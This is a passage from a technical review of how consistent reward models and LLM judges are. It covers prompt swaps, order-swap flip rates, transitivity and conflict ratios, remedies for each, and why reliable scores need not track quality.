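| URM | 99% | 3.25 | 3.12 | 2.16 |
| DPA | 94% | 3.37 | 2.93 | 1.77 |

Guessing would give 20 percent in the first column. For comparison, rewording a prompt moved the same models' scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations, so a random prompt has roughly 8 to 28 times the effect. Prompt length doesn't explain the penalties, since random prompts of nearly the same length as the original gave almost identical results. Three open LLM judges also passed on the HelpSteer data, with penalties of 2.1 to 2.9 standard deviations and the original prompt winning for 86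 to 96 percent of responses.

The most similar prompts are barely harder than random ones. The table shows penalties for prompts chosen with embeddings, and choosing them by shared words gave similar penalties. But the validation set has only about 500 distinct prompts, so the nearest one can still be about an unrelated subject. The prompts for related tasks are closer, and for every model except Tulu-3 they reduce the penalty by 29 to 48 percent.

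Tulu-3's penalty is unusually small, partly because its scores vary a lot between prompts, which inflates the standard deviation used as the unit. Measured against the variation among responses to one prompt, its penalty would be about 1.8 standard deviations. The other models' penalties would still be larger, at 4.0 to 5.2, so Tulu-3 does seem to react less to a mismatch.

Its results also show how offsets affect a swap. Tulu-3's original prompt scored higher than all three related tasks for 96 percent of responses, but higher than all four random prompts for only 88 percent, even though the average penalty was the same. The likely reason is that random prompts have very different offsets, so one of the four will sometimes have an offset high enough to give the top score. A related task probably shares much of the original prompt's offset. The number of alternatives doesn't explain the gap,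 since dropping one random prompt changed Tulu-3's figure by less than a percentage point. With random prompts from the same set, the offsets roughly cancel in the average penalty, but they can still decide individual comparisons.

The right answer is less clear for harder swaps. For a subset of 170 to 199 prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced the original question with a narrower one that covers part of it, and with a broader one that includes it and more. The six models' penalties were 0.70 to 1.29 standard deviations for the narrower question and 0.67 to 1.19 for the broader one. Between 69 and 79 percent of responses scored higher with the original prompt than with the narrower question, but about 90 to 95 percent scored higher with the original than with the broader one.

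When the new prompt asks a broader question, the response should clearly lose points because it leaves something out. But suppose a response explains the causes and effects of a war, and the new prompt asks only for the causes. The response still answers the question in full, and reasonable graders might disagree about whether to deduct a point for the extra material. We can't call an unchanged score a failure here without first deciding how much to deduct for such material.

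### Two controls

To check whether the penalties come from the responses, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every response with the same polite reply, "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." The original prompt then beat the four random ones in 19 to 21 percent of cases, which is about chance. This result supports the procedure but provides little information about the models. With a fixed reply, nothing distinguishes the original prompt from four others drawn from the same set, so any model should get about 20 percent.

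The same control is more informative for the related tasks, where the language model Qwen3-8B wrote the new prompts. For five of the seven models tested, the original prompt again won about as often as chance, which is 25 percent with three rivals. But it won 43 percent of the time for DPA and 47 percent for Skywork-8B. These two models tend to give higher scores under the original prompts than under the new ones, even for the fixed polite reply, which answers neither. Some of their penalty for related tasks therefore does not come from the mismatch. Subtracting the fixed reply's penalty from the response's penalty would remove this part and give a double difference with the fixed reply as the second response.

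The other control concerns the markup around the conversation. Five of the six main models normally read a special token that marks the end of the response. Removing it shrank the penalty for random prompts drastically:

| Reward model | Penalty with end marker | Penalty without it |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 | 3.16 | 0.51 |
| Skywork-8B | 3.60 | 2.22 |
| Tulu-3 | 1.09 | 0.52 |
| ArmoRM | 3.64 | 0.68 |
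| URM | 3.25 | 0.28 |

DPA's input has no such marker, and its penalty stayed at 3.37. Without the marker, URM's score comes from a different token, where the model was presumably never trained to produce an overall score. Someone who ran the swap on URM with this formatting mistake would conclude that its score hardly depends on the prompt. A failed prompt swap is therefore a reason to check the template before attributing the failure to the model.

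### Why the results from 2023 look so much worse

Shen and colleagues' reward models did no better than guessing, while most of the recent ones almost never fail. The obvious explanation is that Contrast Instructions is harder, because its instructions resemble each other by design. Telling two kinds of colour model apart, for example, is more difficult than noticing that a recipe doesn't answer a question about tax.

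This can't be the whole explanation. For the summarisation dataset, Shen and colleagues give an example that pairs an article about a woman who lost her home in a storm with one about a couple who had almost given up hope of having a child. Anyone who reads the articles can match the summaries to them. Yet the reward model's response consistency on this dataset was 47.7 percent, the lowest of the four. If the example is typical, the model failed on easy items too.

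Shen and colleagues attribute the failure to the standard practice of training on preference pairs. The Bradley–Terry models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained on HelpSteer2 pairs suggest that this explanation doesn't hold in general. The version with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a tenth of LLaMA-7B's size, scored 87 to 92 percent of responses higher with the original prompt than with four random ones, across five runs. With 1.7 billion parameters, the figure was 92 to 98 percent. These models started from Qwen3, a much more recent language model than LLaMA. Qwen3 probably already distinguishes relevant from irrelevant text, and the training pairs probably teach the reward model to use that distinction, because the rejected response often ignores part of the request.

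The training target does make some difference. At 1.7 billion parameters, the average penalty was 2.75 standard deviations for regression on ratings and 2.00 for Bradley–Terry. Some of this gap is again due to the unit, since Bradley–Terry scores vary more between prompts. Another version, trained on simplified labels of 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one, had a penalty of only 1.95, although it was slightly more accurate on held-out preference pairs than the regression models (75.3 against 74.5 percent).

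The newer starting models probably matter a lot, and the easier swaps matter too. Nobody can say how much each contributes until someone runs current reward models on Contrast Instructions.

### Missing, shuffled and altered questions

A different experiment seems to contradict the good results. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, argue that reward models for mathematics largely disregard the question. Their scorers estimate the probability that a solution is correct, so they differ from models trained on preferences. Some are outcome models, which judge the finished solution, and others are process models, which judge each step. (For process models, the score of the last step served as the score of the solution.)

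Xu and colleagues damaged the input in several ways. They removed the question altogether, replaced it with the question from another problem, or changed the numbers in it. They also removed parts of the solution. For each version, they measured the absolute change in score, and they had the scorer choose the best of several solutions. The table shows the second test with eight solutions per problem, as the average percentage of problems solved on four mathematics benchmarks:

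| Scorer | No scorer | Question intact | Question removed | Question from another problem | Second half of solution removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 | 64.2 |
| Skywork process model, 7B | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 | 64.3 |
| Llama outcome model, 8B | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.6 |
| Llama process model, 8B | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 29.7 |

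The Skywork scorers chose among solutions from a strong mathematical model, and the Llama scorers among solutions from a small general one.

Because removing the question causes only a small drop, Xu and colleagues conclude that the scorers rate solutions mainly on coherence and depend little on the problem being solved. The drop looks larger when compared with the gain from using the scorers. Choosing among eight solutions with the 7B Skywork model gains only 2.3 points, and removing the question eliminates 0.9 of them. For the Llama outcome model, it eliminates 3.0 of 10.4 points. Across the four scorers, the loss is between about 11 and 39 percent of the gain, though the Skywork percentages are very rough because the gains are so small.

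Most of the benefit remains when the question is removed, which isn't surprising. A solution to a mathematical problem usually includes the numbers and a description of the calculation, so a human grader could also spot a wrong multiplication without seeing the question. The score without the question shows how well correctness can be judged from the solution alone, but not how the scorer uses the question when it has one.

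The swapped question is a better test of that, and the scorers mostly behave as they should. None of the eight solutions answers the new question, so an ideal scorer would rate them all as wrong, and its choice would be no better than a random one. Three of the four scorers do about as well as random choice, or slightly worse. The small Skywork model still keeps 0.8 of its 1.8 points, which might mean that its scores depend only partly on the question. But Xu and colleagues give no margins of error, and a difference this small could be noise.

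The changes in the scores also fit this reading. Removing the question changed the scores least, swapping it changed them moderately, and altering its numbers tended to change them most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. If a question about 12 apples is changed to mention 31, the old solution is wrong and its score ought to drop sharply. The effect of a swap also depends on how many solutions were originally right, because a wrong solution with a score near zero can't drop much further. GSM8K is the easiest of the benchmarks, and the strong mathematical model solves 95.7 percent of it unaided, so its scores can drop the most.

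Xu and colleagues' title therefore seems half right. The scorers are sensitive to whether the solution fits the question, which is what a prompt swap tests. But the experiments don't establish that the scorers check the mathematics, because a scorer that only compared the numbers in the question with those in the solution could produce much the same pattern.

The scores of chat responses seem to depend more on context. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cut 163 conversations down to the user's last message, the score of the final response moved by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations on average, depending on the model. For example, a reply to "make it shorter" is hard to grade without the text it was supposed to shorten.

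### The part of a score that doesn't need the prompt

A score can change sharply under a mismatched prompt and still depend partly on qualities that would raise it under any prompt, such as fluent writing. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao and colleagues, 2025) splits a reward into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski group this work with tests that compare differences between rewards. Any shift shared by all responses to a prompt cancels in these comparisons, as it does in the double difference.

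A simpler split, using only averages, is enough to illustrate the idea:

$$r(x,y)=m+f(x)+g(y)+h(x,y)$$

Here $m$ is the overall mean, $f(x)$ is how far the prompt's average lies from it, and $g(y)$ is the same for the response. The remainder $h(x,y)$ belongs to the combination. In the two-by-two example, the overall mean is 3.25, prompt A has an average of 2 and response a has an average of 3.5. So $f(A)=-1.25$, $g(a)=0.25$, and the remainder is

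$$h(A,a)=3-3.25+1.25-0.25=0.75$$

The remainder is also 0.75 for the other matching pair and −0.75 for both mismatched pairs. In a table with two prompts and two responses, its size is always a quarter of the double difference. Most of the variation in this example comes from the prompts and from whether the response matches the prompt, and hardly any comes from the responses themselves.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted a similar model to their scores under original, random and generic prompts. The match between a response and its own prompt was the largest term, 4 to 18 times as large as the effect of the response. This is further evidence that the reward models use the prompt, but the average size of $g$ doesn't show what $g$ rewards.

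Their comparison with human ratings gives a better idea. For responses to the same HelpSteer prompt, they estimated how many standard deviations the score rises when the human helpfulness rating rises by one. They then did the same with scores from a generic instruction, such as "Please respond.", and from random wrong prompts. The human ratings always refer to the original prompt:

| Reward model | Original prompt | Generic prompt | Random wrong prompts |
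|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Skywork-8B | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.22 |
| Tulu-3 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| URM | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| DPA | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Under a wrong prompt, three of the models give slightly lower scores to the responses that people found more helpful. This makes sense if a helpful response is more specific to its question, and so looks more out of place under another one. Tulu-3, ArmoRM and DPA still favour the more helpful responses, by about a third to a half as much as before. They must be rewarding something that is visible without the question, perhaps clear writing or a reasonable length. (ArmoRM and DPA had HelpSteer ratings in their training data, which may also contribute.)

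A prompt-free part of the score can be reasonable, since clear writing is better than muddled writing under almost any prompt. It becomes a problem when it outweighs the match between response and prompt, because a fluent answer to the wrong question could then beat a clumsy answer to the right one. Response consistency would reveal this problem because it compares two different responses under one prompt, whereas swapping the prompt for a single response would not, because the prompt-free part is the same in both scores and cancels.

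### Changing what the judge should emphasise

With an LLM judge, one can also change the grading instructions and keep the question and response fixed. This differs from a prompt swap because the response still answers its question. Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026), in *PRISM*, use such changes to correct a judge's scores. In one call, they add a sentence telling the judge to give some property, such as coverage or formality, more weight than usual, and in a separate call, less weight than usual. They call these added instructions probes.

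In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol graded the summary "Barca have no plans to replace Luis Enrique" on a scale from 1 to 10. It gave a 6 with the normal instructions, a 5 when the instructions put more weight on how much of the article's important content the summary includes, and a 7 when they put less weight on this. Both changes are sensible for a one-line summary, so a test that required the same score under all three sets of instructions would wrongly count them as errors.

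For each property, the method records two changes, the score with more weight minus the normal score, and the normal score minus the score with less weight. Both are −1 in the example. If $s_0$ is the normal score and $\Delta_j$ are the recorded changes, the corrected score is

$$\hat y=s_0-\sum_j\beta_j\Delta_j$$

The coefficients $\beta_j$ come from a regression on human ratings and are the same for every response. If both coefficients for coverage were 0.2, the corrected score of the summary would be $6+0.2+0.2=6.4$. This would partly offset the judge's low scores for short summaries, if those scores were too low compared with the human ratings.

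Yamamoto and Kuroki checked that the changes were more than noise. They used a judge called Jev, which outputs probabilities for five score levels, to test 14 properties on summaries of 100 news articles. The typical change was 2.5 times the difference between two runs with identical instructions. The ratio ranged from 1.2 for hedging to 4.1 for extractiveness, which is how much a summary copies from the article.

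Part of the change in score comes from adding any instruction at all. For six of the properties, the judge was also told to weight the property "exactly as heavily as you normally would". Compared with this neutral instruction, asking for more weight and asking for less weight often moved the score in the same direction. This shared movement was 0.89 times as large as the movement in opposite directions, so a change in score after a single change of instruction is poor evidence that the judge gives weight to that property.

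The correction improved agreement with human rankings of responses to the same article or story prompt. On summaries, the average rank correlation rose from 0.654 to 0.705 for Jev and from 0.693 to 0.706 for Sol. On short stories, it rose from 0.459 to 0.599 for Jev and from 0.462 to 0.546 for Sol. Methods that have the judge rate several separate criteria did better still in every case except Jev on stories. The correction also needs human ratings to set its coefficients, because a judge's reaction to a probe shows what moves its score but not whether the score was too high or too low.

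## Dependence on the other responses shown

Most of the tests so far score one response at a time. Many LLM judges see two or more responses together, so their verdict on one can depend on the others and on the order of the responses.

An ordinary reward model reads one response at a time, so rivals can't affect its score. It passes every check in this section automatically, however bad its scores are. (The exception is a score that someone has adjusted using the rivals, for example by subtracting the other response's score.)

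### Three checks

The order swap shows a judge the same two responses twice, once with A first and once with B first. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, measure how often the preferred response changes. If $c_{AB}$ is the response the judge prefers with A first, and $c_{BA}$ the one it prefers with B first, the flip rate over $N$ pairs is

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[c_{AB}^{(i)}\neq c_{BA}^{(i)}\big]$$

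The flip rate is 1 for a judge that always picks the first response and about 0.5 for one that picks at random. A judge can have a high flip rate with little net preference for either position, because it can favour the first response in some pairs and the second in equally many others.

Transitivity means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Without ties, three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, and two of these are cycles, so coin tosses would produce cycles in 25 percent of triples. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, also count contradictions that involve ties, such as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. For $n$ responses, their non-transitivity ratio is

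$$\text{NTR}_k=\frac{V_k}{\binom nk}$$

where $V_k$ is the number of groups of $k$ responses that contain at least one contradiction.

Contradictions that involve ties can be reasonable. Suppose three responses have true qualities of 7.0, 7.3 and 7.6, and a judge calls any gap below 0.5 a tie. It will call the first two tied and the last two tied, but prefer the third to the first.

The remaining check compares separate ratings with direct comparisons. Let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the ratings, and let $C$ be 1 if A wins the comparison, −1 if B wins and 0 if they tie. The conflict ratio in *TrustJudge* is the share of pairs for which

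$$\operatorname{sign}(S_A-S_B)\neq C$$

This includes pairs with equal ratings where the judge still picks a winner.

### Rating A higher but preferring B

Suppose a judge rates A 8 and B 7, but prefers B when it sees both. One possible cause is that the ratings discard information. The judge might have these probabilities for each rating:

| | 6 | 7 | 8 | Most likely rating | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
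| Response A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 8 | 7.1 |
| Response B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7 | 7.4 |

The expected ratings favour B, so they agree with the comparison. The conflict arises only because the judge reports the most likely digit.

B may also have been in the position the judge favours, which an order swap would reveal. Or the comparison may expose something the judge missed before. Suppose the question is how to mend a bicycle puncture, and A never mentions checking the tyre for the thorn that caused it. This omission is easy to miss when reading A alone, but obvious next to an answer that includes the step. The judge is then right to prefer B, even though sticking to its ratings would be more consistent. Contrast can also mislead, for example if B stands out only because it has a longer list of tips.

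Equal or nearly equal ratings are harder to interpret. Yagubyan's judges chose between responses with nearly equal average ratings, and Yagubyan argues that forcing a choice can exaggerate weak or non-existent differences. That probably explains some of the unstable choices. But on about half of the questions the choice hardly ever changed, so there the judges were responding to some real difference, though not necessarily one of quality.

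Ratings can also depend on the scale used. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six LLM judges rate the same material from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. After conversion to a common range, each judge's ratings agreed well across scales for tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but much less well for chatbot answers and summaries. Ratings can therefore conflict with comparisons on one scale but not on another.

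### Order swaps with judges from 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran order swaps on 17 judges in March and April 2026. They used 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench and 350 from JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct. The temperature was zero, and they suppressed the models' built-in reasoning, so the results may not hold for judges that reason first. The last column shows agreement between repeated runs on MT-Bench, corrected for chance:

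| Judge | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.7% | 19.6% | 0.889 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |
| Mean of all 17 judges | 9.9% | 17.3% | 0.944 |

The best two judges changed their verdict on only seven or eight of the 350 JudgeBench pairs. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges on MT-Bench, but also had the highest flip rate there and the second-highest on JudgeBench, after GPT-4o-mini (38.0 percent). GPT-5.4-mini had almost no net preference for either position (a bias of 0.013, where 0 means none) but still flipped on 13.7 percent of MT-Bench pairs. Some of those flips are probably noise, since its verdicts also varied between identical runs.

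Shaik and colleagues separated the two effects for four small open judges. Repeating 100 pairs in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the order changed 19 to 47, depending on the judge. In their full test, Qwen3-8B flipped its verdict on 37.3 percent of JudgeBench pairs and 17.3 percent of MT-Bench pairs. Norman and colleagues found similar rates using different grading instructions, so these figures are unlikely to be specific to one prompt.

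Judges also differ in which position they favour. *BayesJudge* (2026) analyses cases in which a judge's verdict on article summaries depended on their order. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 of its 908 cases and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured the second position in 68 of its 142 cases and the first in 38. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second position, by 273 cases to 27. Yet Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. This may partly reflect self-preference, because GPT-4o-mini had written one response in every pair. Even so, it would be risky to correct for a judge's position bias on one task using a measurement from another.

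### Cycles that remain after averaging

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), two older OpenAI models judged responses from three language models to AlpacaEval, a collection of varied instructions. For each instruction, the judges compared the responses in pairs, twice in each order. Xu and colleagues averaged the resulting preferences.

GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive for 4.0 to 8.5 percent of instructions, depending on which three models it compared. The rate was highest when the models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21 to 23 percent for every set of models, close to the 25 percent expected from coin tosses. The order of the responses changed at least one of its preferences on over 96 percent of instructions, so averaging over the two orders left little information about the responses themselves.

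GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where the order of the responses changed none of its preferences, so position wasn't the only cause. A judge can also produce cycles by changing its criteria from pair to pair. It might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for completeness and C to A for clarity. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this situational preference in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They found that having judges write explicit criteria for the question reduced order inconsistency by 16.1 percent and violations of a consistent ranking by 11.0 percent. This supports the explanation, but most of the inconsistency remained.

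Feng and colleagues had judges compare all 15 pairs of six answers to each of 650 questions, showing each pair in both orders. In the harder version, one model wrote all six answers. Even the best judges, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

Their measure of ranking violations is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change to give a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. It overlaps with the order-swap check, because every pair with inconsistent verdicts needs at least one change. In complex tasks, human graders were inconsistent on 33.2 percent of pairs, or about 5.0 of the 15 pairs per question, so order inconsistency alone accounts for at least that many of the 6.5 changes they needed on average. Because people also fail these checks, a judge that fails them isn't necessarily worse than people.

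### What the remedies removed

Wang and colleagues tested remedies on responses to 580 questions from the MT-Bench and ArenaHard benchmarks. The baseline for ratings was a whole number from 1 to 5. Their method uses a 100-point scale and takes the expected value of the rating instead of the most likely number.

For comparisons, the baseline already judged each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. The new method adds up the probabilities of each outcome over the two orders and chooses the outcome with the largest total. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when B comes first, and gives a tie zero probability in both orders. The baseline records a tie, but the new method chooses A because the totals are 1.3 for A and 0.7 for B.

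| Judge | Conflict ratio | Contradictions in groups of four | Contradictions in groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7 → 29.2% | 32.4 → 8.1% | 54.7 → 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7 → 23.8% | 20.3 → 3.8% | 37.0 → 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3 → 14.9% | 7.2 → 1.9% | 15.2 → 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 → 22.6% | 11.7 → 2.8% | 24.3 → 6.0% |

(These rates are not directly comparable with Xu and colleagues' because a group of four contains four triples and a group of five contains ten. A rate of 7.2 percent for groups of four corresponds to between 1.8 and 7.2 percent of triples.)

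Each change to the ratings reduced conflict on its own. For Llama-3.1-70B, expected ratings reduced it to 17.1 percent and the 100-point scale to 17.9 percent. For GPT-4o, the figures were 25.5 and 24.0 percent. Most of the conflict remained even with both changes, so coarse ratings can't be the whole explanation.

Some of the improvement also comes from how the measures count ties. Two equal ratings conflict with any comparison that has a winner. Expected ratings are rarely exactly equal, and even breaking ties between ratings at random would resolve about half of these conflicts. Wang and colleagues also trace most of the contradictions among comparisons to ties, and their method produces fewer ties.

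Their evidence on accuracy has the same problem. The share of comparisons that matched the reference verdict rose from 72.1 to 78.9 percent for Llama-3.2-3B and from 80.4 to 81.6 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. But a tie counts as wrong whenever the reference has a winner, so replacing ties with guesses would also raise this share. A baseline with randomly broken ties would show how much the probabilities contribute. Li and colleagues also found the closest agreement with human ratings on the 0-to-5 scale, with fractions allowed, so a finer scale doesn't guarantee better ratings.

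Averaging the judge's preferences over both orders of each pair, rather than showing the pair in a random order, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitivity by 17 to 44 percent but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Once averaging cancelled GPT-3.5-Turbo's strong position preference, many of its averages were close to 0.5, where a tiny difference decides the winner. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more non-transitive cycles, so improving one check can worsen another.

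Xu and colleagues also tested a round-robin, in which every language model competes against every other one, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to give each language model a single strength. This doesn't remove cycles from the judge's verdicts, but it stops the ranking from depending on one opponent. When they used each of 20 language models in turn as the fixed opponent, only 20 percent of the models kept the same rank throughout.

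They compared the resulting ranking with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, using the Kendall correlation, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The round-robin raised the correlation from 82.1 percent with a fixed opponent to 86.3 percent. This reduced the number of pairs in the wrong order from 17 to 13, out of 190 pairs among 20 models. Both rankings included a correction for the judge's preference for long responses, which helped far more than the round-robin did. Without it, the fixed-opponent ranking had a correlation of 63.2 percent, with 35 pairs in the wrong order.

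### Passing by construction

Averaging both orders guarantees that a judge passes the order swap. The averaged preference for A is

$$\bar p(A\succ B)=\tfrac12\big[p(A\mid A\text{ first})+p(A\mid B\text{ first})\big]$$

and swapping the responses only swaps the two terms. A judge that always picks the first response gets an average of $\tfrac12(1+0)=0.5$ for every pair. It now passes perfectly, although it can't tell any two responses apart. To learn anything about the judge, one has to measure the flip rate before averaging.

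A scorer that always prefers the longer answer is consistent even without averaging. Its preferences don't depend on presentation order, and they are transitive, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. If it also uses the word count as its rating, its ratings and comparisons never conflict.

Flips can still identify verdicts that deserve little trust. Shaik and colleagues' judges agreed with the JudgeBench reference on 47 to 51 percent of the pairs where they flipped, and on 60 to 69 percent of the others. They were therefore still wrong on 31 to 40 percent of the pairs where order made no difference. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), which studies judges that grade with written criteria, similarly finds that removing position bias leaves other biases in place and doesn't necessarily improve agreement with human ratings.

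Position-consistent accuracy combines the order swap with correct labels by counting a pair only if the judge is right in both orders. Without ties, it equals

$$(1-\text{flip rate})\times\text{accuracy on pairs that do not flip}$$

On this measure, a judge that always picks the first response scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 25 percent. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports it on part of JudgeBench for generative reward models trained on their own majority verdicts, without human labels. The score rose from 50.0 to 56.1 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 54.3 to 56.9 percent for Qwen3-8B. The scorer that prefers longer answers would do well only if the longer answers in the test were usually correct.

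## Validity, or whether a consistent score tracks quality

Suppose a scorer gives a response the same number on every run, under every wording of the question and next to any set of rivals. It is tempting to conclude that the number measures how good the response is. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The score hardly changes when someone repeats the scoring or makes a harmless edit.
2. A score that consisted mostly of random noise would change.
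3. So the score isn't mostly random noise.
4. So the score measures quality.

The first three steps are fine, but the fourth doesn't follow, because a score can reflect things that are neither noise nor quality. To make this concrete, split the score of a response into three parts:

$$s=q+b+e$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the response, $b$ is an error that recurs in every run, and $e$ is a random error that differs from run to run. Repeated scoring shows how large $e$ is but can't separate $q$ from $b$. For example, if a judge gives an extra point to any response with a bulleted list, that point is part of $b$.

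A larger recurring error $b$ can raise reliability. Suppose the three parts are independent, $q$ has a variance of 1, and $e$ has a variance of 0.02. If $b$ has a variance of 1, the reliability is $2/2.02$, or 0.990, and the score's correlation with quality is 0.70. If $b$ has a variance of 9, the reliability rises to 0.998 and the correlation falls to 0.32.

Other checks catch some of the recurring errors that repeated scoring misses, because they make those errors show up as differences between scores. For example, swapping the order of two responses exposes a preference for whichever comes first. But each check exposes only errors that depend on what it changes. If a reward model gives bulleted lists an extra point regardless of how the prompt is worded, rewording the prompt won't expose that error.

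### Three artificial scorers

It helps to run the checks on three scorers that plainly don't measure quality. Two appeared in earlier sections, one that always returns 7 and one that counts the words in the response. The third measures word overlap, the share of the prompt's content words that also appear in the response.

The content words in the question "At what Celsius temperature does water boil at sea level?" are Celsius, temperature, water, boil, sea and level. The answer "At sea level, water boils at a temperature of 100 degrees Celsius" contains all six (counting "boils" as "boil"), so its overlap is 1. The same sentence with 50 in place of 100 also has an overlap of 1.

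| Check | Always 7 | Word counter | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated scoring | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Rewording the prompt | Passes | Passes | Passes if the key words stay |
| Prompt swap | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Change of rivals | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Comparability across prompts | Fails | Passes only if longer answers are better | Passes only if answers that echo the prompt are better |
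| True answer against a false one in similar words | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The overlap scorer does well on the prompt swap. The answer about boiling water gets 0 when the question is "Who wrote Don Quixote?" If the question asks for Fahrenheit instead, the score falls slightly, to 5/6, which is the right direction.

Its weak point is rewording. Under "How hot in Celsius must water be to boil at sea level?", the answer also gets 5/6, because it doesn't contain "hot". A harmless rewording therefore lowers the score as much as the switch to Fahrenheit. A scorer that compared embeddings instead of words would probably handle the paraphrase better, but it might still give nearly the same score to 100 degrees and 50 degrees.

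The last row of the table isn't really a consistency check. It requires someone who knows the boiling point of water.

### What reliability does rule out

Low reliability does put a limit on quality. Let $t=q+b$ be the stable part of the score, and let $\rho$ be the reliability, the share of the score's variance that comes from $t$. The random error has no correlation with quality, so

$$\operatorname{corr}(s,q)=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(t,q)}{\sigma_s\,\sigma_q}=\operatorname{corr}(t,q)\,\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}=\operatorname{corr}(t,q)\,\sqrt{\rho}\;\le\;\sqrt{\rho}$$

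The assumption about random error is easy to defend for repeated runs of one judge. The error is the gap between one score and that response's own long-run average, so over many independent runs it averages to zero for good and bad responses alike. But the bound requires a reliability figure for the same kind of responses, since reliability depends on how much the responses vary.

A reliability of 0.58, which GPT-4o-mini had in Yagubyan's experiment, limits the score's correlation with quality to 0.76. A reliability of 0.98 raises that limit to 0.99. Reliability sets no minimum, so even a perfectly reliable score can have a zero or negative correlation with quality.

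The bound is more informative when the repeats cover more sources of error. In the earlier example of a judge whose scores depended on the wording of its instructions, reliability was 0.98 across ten repeats of one wording but 0.75 across different wordings. The corresponding bounds are 0.99 and 0.87.

Failing a consistency check can count against a score more than passing counts for it. Suppose half of a large group of scorers are good at recognising quality, and 95 percent of the good ones and 90 percent of the bad ones pass a test of repeated scoring. About 51 percent of the scorers that pass are good, barely more than the original half, but only a third of those that fail are good.

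There are two exceptions, where we learn little from a failure. The first is a harmless offset. If a reward model adds half a point to every response whenever the prompt begins with a greeting, it fails a strict rewording test but still picks the same best answer out of sixteen.

The second exception is a rewording that changes the task, as happened when Chen and colleagues tried to pad scientific claims with empty words. Their language model added phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but add a claim that isn't in the evidence. For 67.4 percent of the first 46 padded sentences, most of the human annotators found that the padding had changed how much the sentence claimed, so a judge that changed its verdict on this batch would often have been right. Three revisions of the instructions didn't solve the problem, but a fixed list of forbidden phrases reduced the figure to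 10.9 percent.

### Judges that hold steady when the meaning changes

The padding was part of an experiment that measured the invariance and sensitivity of LLM judges. The criterion was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One language model edited the claims, and another from a different family checked the edits. Three people then compared the original and edited sentences, without knowing which was which, and decided which claimed too much, if either did.

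After human review, the set contained 246 edits that changed the meaning and 96 that didn't. The harmless edits altered the format, style or clause order. Seven LLM judges graded the sentences on a fixed scale. Chen and colleagues converted the grades into verdicts using a separate cut-off for each judge, chosen so that at least 90 percent of the harmless edits left the verdict unchanged.

On average, the verdict stayed the same for 94.5 percent of the harmless edits (an invariance of 0.945) and changed for only 31.9 percent of the meaningful ones (a sensitivity of 0.319). A meaningful edit was nearly six times as likely as a harmless one to change the verdict, but the judges still missed about two thirds of the meaningful edits. The best of the seven judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a sensitivity of 0.561.

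The judges missed some kinds of change more than others. Strengthening a quantifier, for instance from "some" to "all", changed the verdict 44.5 percent of the time, while deleting a hedge changed it 21.0 percent of the time. All seven judges responded more to edits that made a claim cover more cases (0.383 overall) than to edits that made it sound more certain (0.262 overall).

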